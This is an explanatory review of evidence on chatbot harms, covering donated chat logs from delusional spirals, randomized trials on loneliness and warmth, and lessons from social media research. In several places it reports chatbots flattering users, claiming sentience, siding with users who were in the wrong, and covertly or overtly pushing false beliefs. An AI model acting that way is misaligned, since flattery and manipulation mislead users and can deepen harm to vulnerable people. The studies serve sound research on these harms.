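Which user counts as the heaviest depends on how use is measured. The largest log that Moore and colleagues studied has 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day. Another user's log covers 1,006 days, the longest period in the study, but has only about 18 messages a day. The longest single conversation, at 5,067 messages, came very early in a third user's chat history.

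Dose can also mean exposure to a kind of reply. Two men might each spend an hour a day with ChatGPT, one working on spreadsheets while ChatGPT tells the other that he is a prophet. If flattery does the damage, counting minutes wrongly gives both men the same dose. If the harm comes from lost sleep instead, the hours after midnight matter most.

None of these measures can produce a dose-response curve from donated logs. A curve requires the share of people harmed at each level of use, and among donors who all came to harm, that share is 100% at every level. The logs also include few light users to compare. Fourteen of the 19 logs have nearly 5,000 messages or more, and the other five contain one conversation each, so nobody knows how much those five people chatted overall.

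It may seem telling that so many donors were heavy users, since most people who use chatbots are not. But the number of donors depends on three things:

donors at a given dose = users at that dose × risk at that dose × chance that a harmed user donates

We know only how many people donated logs. Heavy users have more logs to donate and may be more likely to blame the chatbot. A delusional spiral is also, by definition, a long exchange, so a light user can hardly have one.

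Comparing donors with each other wouldn't establish whether heavier use does more harm, even if researchers had measured how badly each donor suffered. Light users might donate their logs only after severe harm, while heavy users might donate after milder harm. Heavy use could then look safer than light use among donors.

### Romantic messages and long conversations

Moore and colleagues found a link between what a message contains and how long the conversation continues. They counted how many messages followed each one in the same conversation, then compared messages with and without a given content label, controlling for how far through the conversation they appeared. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. When the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, it was more than 50% longer.

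This result is about engagement, not harm. It shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, which could be because romance prolongs a conversation or because it takes a long conversation for romance to develop. The analysis doesn't show that romance prolongs conversations, because it mostly compares their total lengths. At any given relative position, the number of messages left is proportional to the total. For example, halfway through, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left and one of 100 has 50.

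Users attached to a chatbot also had a practical reason to stay in one conversation. Some of the 19 feared losing "their" chatbot and devised rituals and coded messages to carry its memory into the next session.

In their abstract, Moore and colleagues write that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement". In their conclusion, they write less carefully that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". A better comparison would start with conversations that had all reached, say, 50 messages, and test whether those that had already turned romantic went on longer. Even then, a difference could reflect the user's mood rather than the messages.

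### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of chatting with three kinds of task.

Some participants chatted by text, some with a chatbot that had an engaging voice, and some with one that had a more distant, professional voice. Within each group, some received a daily prompt on a personal topic, such as a treasured memory, some received one on an impersonal topic, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. Everyone was supposed to chat for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

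The trial randomly assigned voices and topics, but participants could chat for longer than five minutes if they wanted to. Its evidence on the amount of use is therefore only observational.

The first version, from March 2025, reported mixed effects, which are summarized in a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. With longer use, however, the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialized less.

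In October 2025, Fang and colleagues revised the paper and retitled it *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The subtitle no longer describes the study as randomized. They now report no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

Both versions cover the same 981 people, so the change probably comes from the analysis. The early results on voices and topics depended on holding usage time constant. But participants chose how long to chat after being assigned a chatbot, and the chatbot may have influenced that choice. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. Someone who chats for 20 minutes a day with a dull voice probably differs from someone who chats as long with an engaging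 one. Comparing people with equal usage time therefore undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

The number of comparisons was another problem. Comparing two voices with text, and two kinds of task with a third, on four outcomes makes 16 comparisons, before testing whether any effect changes with usage time. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one of the 16 being significant at the usual 5% level.

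Voices and topics may still make a difference despite the revised result. People assigned to a voice could also type, which blurred the conditions. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, and nobody averaged more than 28 minutes, a thirtieth of Allan Brooks's 14 hours a day.

Participants as a whole were less lonely after four weeks and also socialized less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. A later experiment covered by Fortune (2026) included such a group.

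### A slope without an effect

The link between heavier use and worse outcomes remains, but it could appear even if the chatbot had no effect on users. For example, in a group of 1,000 people, 200 might be lonely and score 3 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 2. If half of the lonely people and an eighth of the others become heavy users, the 200 heavy users will average 2.5 and the 800 light users about 2.1, even though nobody's score has changed.

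In a year-long survey described by PsyPost, researchers found initial evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots and that this use may later make them lonelier.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, though, starting differences explain little of the link. Phang and colleagues give the correlations for socializing, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. People who socialized less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (−0.09). The correlation between use and the change in socializing was stronger, at −0.217. People who started with low scores tended to improve a little (−0.069 between starting score and change), perhaps because unusually low scores tend to drift back towards the average. The standard formula for a partial correlation removes the influence of the starting score:

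(−0.217 − 0.09 × 0.069) ÷ √[(1 − 0.09²) × (1 − 0.069²)] ≈ −0.225

The link becomes slightly stronger, so heavy users did not fare worse merely because they were less sociable to begin with. It is still modest, since a correlation of this size accounts for about 5% of the variation between people.

An event during the four weeks could still explain the link between heavier use and loneliness. In another invented trial, the chatbot again has no effect, and all 1,000 people start with a loneliness score of 2. During the month, 100 of them go through a breakup or lose a job, which raises their score by one point whatever they do. Half of these 100 then become heavy users of the chatbot, compared with a tenth of the other 900.

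| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 140 | 860 |
| People who had a bad month | 50 | 50 |
| Average rise in loneliness | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The average rise is six times as large among heavy users. Adjusting for starting scores makes no difference, because everyone started with the same score. The real trial's results are consistent with this explanation, but also with a chatbot drawing people away from their friends.

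The companion paper shows how people's own choices can distort such comparisons. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations from late 2024, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where the researchers assigned the mode, voice users did not clearly show more of these signs, and ChatGPT's own replies showed more of them in text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversations choose voice. Someone who saw only the first sample could easily have concluded that talking aloud makes people emotional.

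### The heaviest users of voice mode

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users outside the trial. Each day, they took the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, added them to a group of heavy users, and tracked them from then on. For comparison, they took a random sample of that mode's users. They used automatic classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names.

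All of these signs were more common among heavy users, and some were more than twice as common. But in a survey that 4,076 people chose to answer, the two groups gave fairly similar answers. Heavy users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

Even within the heavy group, emotional use was concentrated in a few users. Of about 6,000 heavy users who chatted mainly in English, the majority almost never showed most of the signs, while a few showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations. If harm is equally concentrated, average harm could stay nearly flat as use increases, even though a small minority gets much worse.

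The researchers also checked whether emotional use grew over time. Among people active on at least 14 days, it stayed level or fell for most and rose for a minority. This is some evidence against the idea that continued use makes most people increasingly dependent. But people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and if they were also unusually emotional that day, a later decline would be unsurprising. The researchers had no information about events in these people's lives, so they could not tell why some became more emotional.

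### Randomizing warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned a dose of warmth rather than time. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Their vector made Llama-3.1-70B more relationship-seeking, so that it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. They multiplied the vector by different numbers between −1 and +1 to create five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm. At zero, the model behaved as usual.

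They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the chatbot could remember earlier chats. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first four rows use 100-point scales, and the last two use standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people normally differ.

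| Outcome | Difference | Pattern across doses |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Highest at a moderate dose |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points | Highest at a moderate dose |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | Highest at a moderate dose |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 points | Rises with dose |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | No detectable effect |
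| Social health | 0.04 SD | No detectable effect |

Attachment peaked at +0.5 and was lower at +1, where people also found the chatbot less appealing. A developer who made an extremely warm chatbot a little less warm might therefore make people more attached to it. Only five doses were tested, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below +0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at +0.28.

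Belief in AI consciousness did not peak at moderate levels of use, so different outcomes can have different dose-response curves. This belief is common in AI-associated delusions, but the belief alone is not a delusion, and most participants thought AI was not conscious.

People liked the warm versions less as the weeks passed. They rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues looked for individuals who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The evidence for this is fairly weak, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025, or about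 0.05 in the more usual two-sided test.

The trial provides good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change how attached people become, because loneliness or a bad month could not affect which version a person got. It did not find that warmth harmed mental health. But people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

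The trial cannot show what more hours of use would do, because everyone had the same schedule. Kirk and colleagues compared these participants with 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Those who had chatted for a month had twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or the single-conversation study.

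### Assigning the amount of use

Researchers could ask people who already chat for hours to follow a randomly assigned daily limit, such as 30 minutes, an hour or no limit. Similar limits have been tested on social media use. In a trial reported by PsyPost, participants limited to an hour a day cut their use by 78 minutes on average and became less lonely than a control group. In another set of studies, most young adults given a 30-minute limit did not comply. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, even those who cut back reported no greater improvement than people who used social media as usual.

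When many people ignore a limit, comparing those who obeyed it with those who didn't brings back the problem of self-selected dose, because someone who is having a good month may find it easier to put the phone down. Researchers can instead compare everyone who was given the limit with everyone who was not, and calculate:

effect per minute = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in average minutes

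If the group with the limit chats for 30 minutes less a day on average and scores 0.06 points lower on loneliness, the estimated effect is 0.002 points per minute of daily use. This assumes that the limit affects loneliness only by reducing use, and that every minute has the same effect. The second assumption is doubtful given the curves that Kirk and colleagues found for warmth, and testing several limits would help check it.

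Use can also vary for reasons unrelated to a user's state of mind. An outage or a new cap on free messages reduces chatting among contented and lonely people alike. The company's records would show how much each person's use fell, but researchers would still have to measure how those people were doing, including those who never complained.

In any of these designs, people who drop out can distort the result. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of the participants in their month-long trial. Phang and colleagues report that 1,558 of the 2,539 people who joined the MIT and OpenAI trial did not complete it. The published averages for the 981 who finished would be the same even if ten of the others had left because they had become dangerously attached to ChatGPT.

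## What have randomized trials and cohort studies found, and could they detect rare harms?

Several newer trials, unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, can test whether chatbots make people lonelier. Others test whether chatbots change what people believe. But the researchers did not set out to measure delusions or suicide.

### Adding a daily conversation

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) describe the largest of these trials in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked half of the French adults taking part to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with a chatbot of their choice. The other half carried on as usual, which could include using AI, according to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026). *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports 12,365 participants, or about 6,180 in each group.

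After four weeks, the people assigned to the conversations were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone. On average they enjoyed the conversations, though, so asking users whether they like a chatbot is a poor way to tell whether it is good for them.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the analysis plan written before the trial, set out two opposite predictions. Talking to a chatbot might help people sort out their feelings and encourage them to see friends, or it might keep them dwelling on their problems and take the place of company. The results fit the second prediction. But the researchers did not collect the conversations, so nobody can check whether the people who became lonelier had been dwelling on their problems or whether the chatbots had flattered them. Donated logs contain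 the conversations but have no comparison group.

The control group also had no daily task. Thinking about one's worries every day might make a person feel lonelier even without a chatbot's replies, and this trial can't separate that effect from the chatbot's.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, some texted a fellow student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam worked no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling.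 The researchers caution that their study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. They assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

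Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. This is only a correlation, since the researchers could not assign people to see Replika as humanlike. The control group showed a weaker link of the same kind, because people attributed some humanlike qualities even to the word games.

These two smaller trials may seem to contradict the French one, but they were too small to detect a modest effect. For two groups of equal size, the smallest effect that a trial will usually detect is roughly:

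smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of people in each group, and the effect is in standard deviations (SD). The 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Adjusting for people's starting scores can make smaller effects detectable.

| Trial | People per group | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | about 6,180 | 0.05 SD |
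| Li and colleagues | about 99 | 0.40 SD |
| Guingrich and Graziano | about 78 | 0.45 SD |

If chatting with Replika raised loneliness by 0.1 SD, a trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's would miss the increase about nine times out of ten. The French trial could detect an increase of 0.05 SD, but that is far too small to notice in any one person. A statistically reliable increase in loneliness therefore does not mean that participants became much lonelier.

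### Taking ChatGPT away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices (Dolan 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*).

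Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). People in the two-week group also spent more time socializing and saw more people in person. Some wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, so the result suggests that even practical use may replace some human contact.

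This is a randomized version of dechallenge, or stopping a suspect drug. Participants could use AI again afterwards, which was a rechallenge of sorts. Two weeks later, the estimated difference in loneliness was slightly larger, at 0.16 SD. If using ChatGPT directly made people lonely, the difference should have started to shrink. Perhaps some participants had gone back to asking colleagues and relatives for help, and kept doing so.

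The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of at least 0.30 SD, three times what they found. When a study has too few participants to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too high. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, which could have influenced their answers. The researchers departed from their original analysis plan, but the planned analysis gave similar estimates.

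Still, loneliness rose in France when people added conversations with AI and fell in the United States when people gave up AI. These results make a small average effect on loneliness fairly plausible, at least over a few weeks.

### Changing what people believe

Experiments on beliefs are closer to the subject of the logs. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers randomly gave them a version that approved of what they had done or one that disapproved.

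| Outcome, on a 7-point scale | Difference with the approving version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

Effects on the first two outcomes were larger in the other two experiments, where people only imagined being in a quarrel. Because people were assigned at random, the chatbot's replies must have caused the differences between the groups. But the experiments had no neutral version of the chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap could therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves, rather than the approving one making them surer.

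Cheng and colleagues also tested how often 11 widely used models approve of what users do. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Exposure to sycophancy is evidently very common, but most people exposed to it do not develop delusions. If sycophancy contributes to delusions, it probably does so together with something else, such as a vulnerability to psychosis or very long hours of use.

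A chatbot can also make ordinary adults believe something false about the world. Direct evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and it substantially raised or lowered average belief accordingly. However, when the chatbot misled people, it was following instructions to do so, and a later correction reversed the effect, whereas a delusion is usually much harder to correct.

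People in these experiments had to talk about the topic, so the results may exaggerate how much chatbots change minds in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. Some spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and a third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

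This is good reason not to assume that weeks of chatting multiply the effect of one conversation, but it is less reassuring about delusional spirals. An economic policy may come up only occasionally, whereas Allan Brooks discussed his discovery for most of the day. The covert chatbot also argued against what people already thought, while a chatbot in a delusional spiral mostly agrees with the user, and people may resist agreement much less.

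### A year of surveys

None of these trials lasted longer than eight weeks. For their cohort study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four surveys, according to PsyPost. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, such as for company or advice on life decisions.

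The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and a broader measure of social connection. On both measures, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. People who increased their use later felt more isolated, but greater use did not predict a significant loss of social connection.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (2026), is that a person's sense of social connection is fairly stable, so chatbot use would affect passing feelings of isolation first. This is plausible, but a single question is usually a noisier measure than a longer scale, and testing two measures makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

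Their surveys also covered breakups, relocations and other major life events. These events did not predict greater chatbot use four months later, which is some evidence against the idea that a difficult period causes both heavy use and loneliness. It doesn't rule this out, because a burst of chatting right after a breakup would fall in the same four-month period as the breakup and would not count as a later increase.

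Folk and Dunn measured feelings, not diagnoses, and their cohort was too small to show much about psychosis anyway. Jongsma and colleagues estimated a pooled rate of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 person-years. At that rate, one would expect 0.6 new cases in a year among all 2,149 participants, and 0.16 among the 600 or so who used chatbots socially.

### How many people would a trial need?

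The French trial had far more people but lasted only 28 days. If chatbots had no effect on psychosis, the expected number of new cases in the group assigned to the conversations would be:

6,180 × (28 ÷ 365) × (26.6 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.13

If the conversations doubled the risk, the expected number of cases would rise to about 0.25, but there would still be a 69% chance that nobody in either group developed a psychotic disorder. A trial this size could reliably detect an increase in risk only if it were roughly 65-fold or more.

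The number of people needed to detect a smaller increase is approximately:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the chatbot, p₂ is the risk with it, and 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 in the earlier formula. Over 28 days, p₁ is about two in 100,000. If the chatbot doubles it, p₂ is about four in 100,000, and the trial needs about 1.15 million people per group.

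| Increase in risk | People per group, 28-day trial | People per group, one-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3,840,000 | 295,000 |
| 2 times | 1,150,000 | 88,000 |
| 5 times | 144,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 times | 52,000 | 4,000 |

The last two rows are rough estimates because the result would depend on about a dozen cases. The table also assumes that everyone follows instructions and nobody drops out. A year-long trial needs fewer people, but participants would have to use chatbots as assigned, or avoid them, for the whole year.

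More common outcomes are much easier to study. A trial would need about 3,200 people per group to detect a rise in serious suicidal thoughts among young Americans over a year, from the 12.6% that Platformer cited to 15%. Such a trial is feasible, but it would not show whether chatbots increase deaths by suicide.

Researchers also have to detect any cases that occur during a trial. The outcomes in the French analysis plan are survey answers, such as life satisfaction and meals eaten alone, and do not include diagnoses or hospital admissions. The main analysis covers people who completed the final survey, and the researchers expected a fifth of participants to drop out before then. A participant who was in a psychiatric hospital on day 28 would probably have appeared in the data only as a missing survey.

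Suppose the researchers had checked all 6,180 people and found no new psychosis. The risk over 28 days could still be as high as one in 2,060, by the rule of thumb for zero cases (3 divided by the number of people). If all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users faced that risk, about 580,000 of them would develop psychosis every 28 days. Nobody has suggested a number close to that, but a trial of this size could not rule it out, even with no cases.

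### The people and hours that trials leave out

A larger trial would still miss the harm if the people most at risk did not take part. The French analysis plan excludes only people who fail an attention check, so people with a mental illness were not barred. But someone who is becoming psychotic may be unlikely to sign up for a survey panel or finish a month-long study. The Stanford-led trial required participants to agree in advance to stop using AI in exchange for payment, which would exclude anyone too attached to ChatGPT to give it up.

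Guingrich and Graziano asked participants about their mental health and planned a separate analysis of vulnerable people. But the Replika group had only 78 people, so they could detect only very large differences between vulnerable people and the rest. Cheng and colleagues rightly designed their experiments to minimize the risk to participants, so their results provide little evidence about the most dangerous conversations. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

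Suppose 1% of the population accounts for half of all new psychotic disorders, and none of these people join the trial. The participants' background risk would be about half that of the general population, so the trial would need about twice as many people to detect the same relative increase. If chatbots harm only that 1%, a trial of any size would miss the harm.

A trial can also last as long as a delusional spiral but involve far too little chatting to resemble the cases in the logs. Brooks's spiral lasted about as long as Guingrich and Graziano's trial, but he spent some 300 hours with ChatGPT, while the trial required participants to spend only three and a half hours with Replika. Few volunteers with a job could chat for as long as Brooks did, even if it were ethical to ask them.

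### Small averages and severe cases

Trials usually report the average difference between groups, and very different patterns can produce the same average. An average rise in loneliness of 0.1 SD could mean that everyone became slightly lonelier, or that one person in 20 became lonelier by 2 SD, a severe change, while the other 19 stayed the same.

If one person in 1,000 became lonelier by 2 SD, the average would rise by 0.002 SD. A trial would need about 3.9 million people per group to detect that. The French trial would almost certainly miss it, and a report of no significant effect on loneliness would be accurate even if about six people in the chatbot group had become that much lonelier.

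Costello and colleagues give a real example of an average hiding a difference. Their chatbot could shift average belief substantially in either direction, but it produced more large changes when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. Effects may also differ between groups of users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who turned to AI companions for emotional support. That finding does not establish whether the companions caused the lower well-being, but it suggests that the next trial should include people like these.

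A null result in a trial like Guingrich and Graziano's is therefore weak evidence against rare, severe harm, and severe cases cannot show that chatbots harm the average user. Suppose a chatbot made a million people slightly less lonely, by 0.05 standard deviations each, but caused a lasting delusion in 100 of them. Users would still be less lonely on average, and a support group could collect 100 true accounts of delusions. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Even if the chatbot caused that improvement, the result would not cast doubt on anyone's account of a delusional spiral.

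In court, both sides could easily misuse these studies. A chatbot company could cite Guingrich and Graziano as evidence that three weeks of light use does not make the typical person much lonelier, but the study does not show that the company's product cannot cause psychosis. A plaintiff could cite the French trial to show that personal conversations with chatbots can do some harm, but she would need other evidence that they can cause delusions and that they caused hers.

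## What did social media research learn from the same kinds of evidence?

Years before anyone donated a chat log, researchers, parents and courts were arguing about whether Facebook and Instagram harmed teenagers. They had much the same kinds of evidence, including exported account data, leaked company research and the posts a girl had saved before she died. Better data settled some of the arguments about measurement but not those about cause, which continue even though a jury has now decided one person's case.

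### What people remember and what the device recorded

Most early studies asked people how much time they spent on social media. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 106 results from studies that had both people's own estimates and records of their use. The correlation between the two was 0.38, so the estimates accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in recorded use.

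Errors of this size can hide a real link. If they are unrelated to people's mood, the correlation that a survey finds between use and depression is roughly:

observed correlation = true correlation × 0.38

A true correlation of 0.20 would then look like 0.08. But the errors may depend on mood. If unhappy people overestimate their time online, a survey will find a link between unhappiness and time online even where none exists.

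Questionnaires about problematic use, which ask about things like losing control, matched the records even less well, with a correlation of 0.25. They are therefore a poor measure of time spent, but that doesn't make them wrong about problematic use, because someone can feel out of control at 20 minutes a day.

European law gave researchers a way to get better records. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, in many cases in a form that other software can read. The large platforms added download buttons, and researchers began asking people for the files. *A framework for privacy preserving digital trace data collection through data donation* (Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues, 2022) describes a careful way to do this. Participants download their file, and a program on their own computer extracts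 only what the study needs. They then review the extract and decide whether to send it. This works well for timestamps and counts, but a study of delusional spirals needs the text of the conversations.

Every step loses some people:

share who donate = share who agree × share who request the file × share who come back for it × share who manage to upload it

If four in five people completed each of four steps, only 41% would donate. Actual donation rates vary widely. *Linking surveys and digital trace data* (Silber, Breuer and colleagues, 2022) compared requests for Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and health app data, and found that payment and the method of sharing, which determines how much work donors have to do, were particularly important.

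The resulting samples are often small. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Social Media Data Donations*, van Driel, Giachanou and colleagues (2022) collected 110 Instagram files from 102 Dutch adolescents and found the process complex and laborious. A sample that size can show what an Instagram file contains, but it is too small to find a rare harm.

For *Understanding the Digital Lives of Youth*, another Instagram study, Ali, Razi and colleagues (2022) collected private messages from 100 people aged 13 to 21, who marked their own conversations as safe or unsafe. The unsafe conversations included unwanted sexual approaches and exchanges about mental health. They were significantly shorter than the others, which suggests that young people left when they felt unsafe. Users in a delusional spiral usually do not feel threatened by the chatbot, so they stay. Searching for conversations that users tried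 to leave would therefore miss many spirals.

These donors had also supplied ordinary conversations, so the researchers could compare bad and good exchanges involving the same person. That controls for differences between people, such as age or family background, but not for differences between a person's good and bad weeks. It also can't show how young people who donated nothing were doing.

### A collection of regretted videos

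The closest parallel to the donated chat logs is RegretsReporter, a browser extension from Mozilla, the organization behind Firefox. It let people report YouTube videos they wished they had not watched. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed the extension and sent 3,362 reports, fewer than one for every ten installations.

YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71% of the videos that Mozilla's volunteers reported. Whether that is high depends on how much of all viewing comes from recommendations. In 2018 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's product chief, put that share at more than 70% of watch time. If the same share held for Mozilla's volunteers, and for the number of videos watched as well as watch time, they would have been no more likely to report a recommended video than any other.

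Mozilla had a better comparison, because its extension also recorded how volunteers reached the videos they did not report. Volunteers were 40% more likely to regret recommended videos than videos they had searched for. Mozilla could not have compared these rates using the 3,362 reports alone. The rate of regrets was also 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language, a warning for anyone who studies chatbots only in English.

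The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for complaining about YouTube, so their rate of regret was probably not typical. Recommended videos may also have seemed more regrettable partly because people blame themselves less for videos they didn't look for.

Mozilla later used the extension for an experiment with more than 20,000 participants, *Does This Button Work?* (2022). The extension added a button for rejecting a recommendation. Random assignment determined which of several kinds of feedback, if any, pressing it sent to YouTube. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and "Dislike" only 12%. These volunteers were also self-selected, but because feedback was assigned at random, their interest in the subject couldn't explain the difference between the buttons. The buttons may still work differently for other people.

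### What Meta asked teenage girls

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published findings from internal research at Facebook, now Meta. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied the documents. One slide that became famous read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The figures came from surveys in which teenagers judged Instagram's effect on them. They are easy to misread because they refer to different groups.

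| Finding | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies | 32% | Teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies |
| Traced their suicidal thoughts to Instagram | 13% in Britain, 6% in the United States | Teenagers who reported such thoughts |
| Had suicidal thoughts that they felt began on Instagram | about 1% | All teenagers in the survey |

The last row comes from Meta's reply, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). Meta was right to complain about the denominator, since the slide's wording suggests a third of all girls. But 1% is not reassuring on a platform with many millions of teenage users.

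Meta also pointed out that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and sadness, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than to say it made it worse. The exception was body image. If the 32% counts as evidence of harm, the other answers should count as evidence of benefit. I would put limited weight on either, because a girl can notice that she feels worse after scrolling, but she cannot know how she would have felt if she had spent the evening comparing herself with classmates or magazines instead. People who fill in a form about chatbot harm likewise cannot know how they would have felt without the chatbot.

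These surveys had one advantage over an appeal for harmful experiences because they also included teenagers who had no complaint. They may have been most valuable as evidence of what Meta knew. Even if the girls were wrong about the cause, the company had a reason to investigate.

### The contents of one account

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. According to evidence at her inquest in September 2022, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months. About 2,100 of them (13%, or more than eleven a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

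The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. An inquest in England establishes who died and how, but cannot decide whether a company is liable. Saying that content made a "more than minimal" contribution is a weaker claim than saying she would have lived without Instagram, and the contents of an account can support it much more easily.

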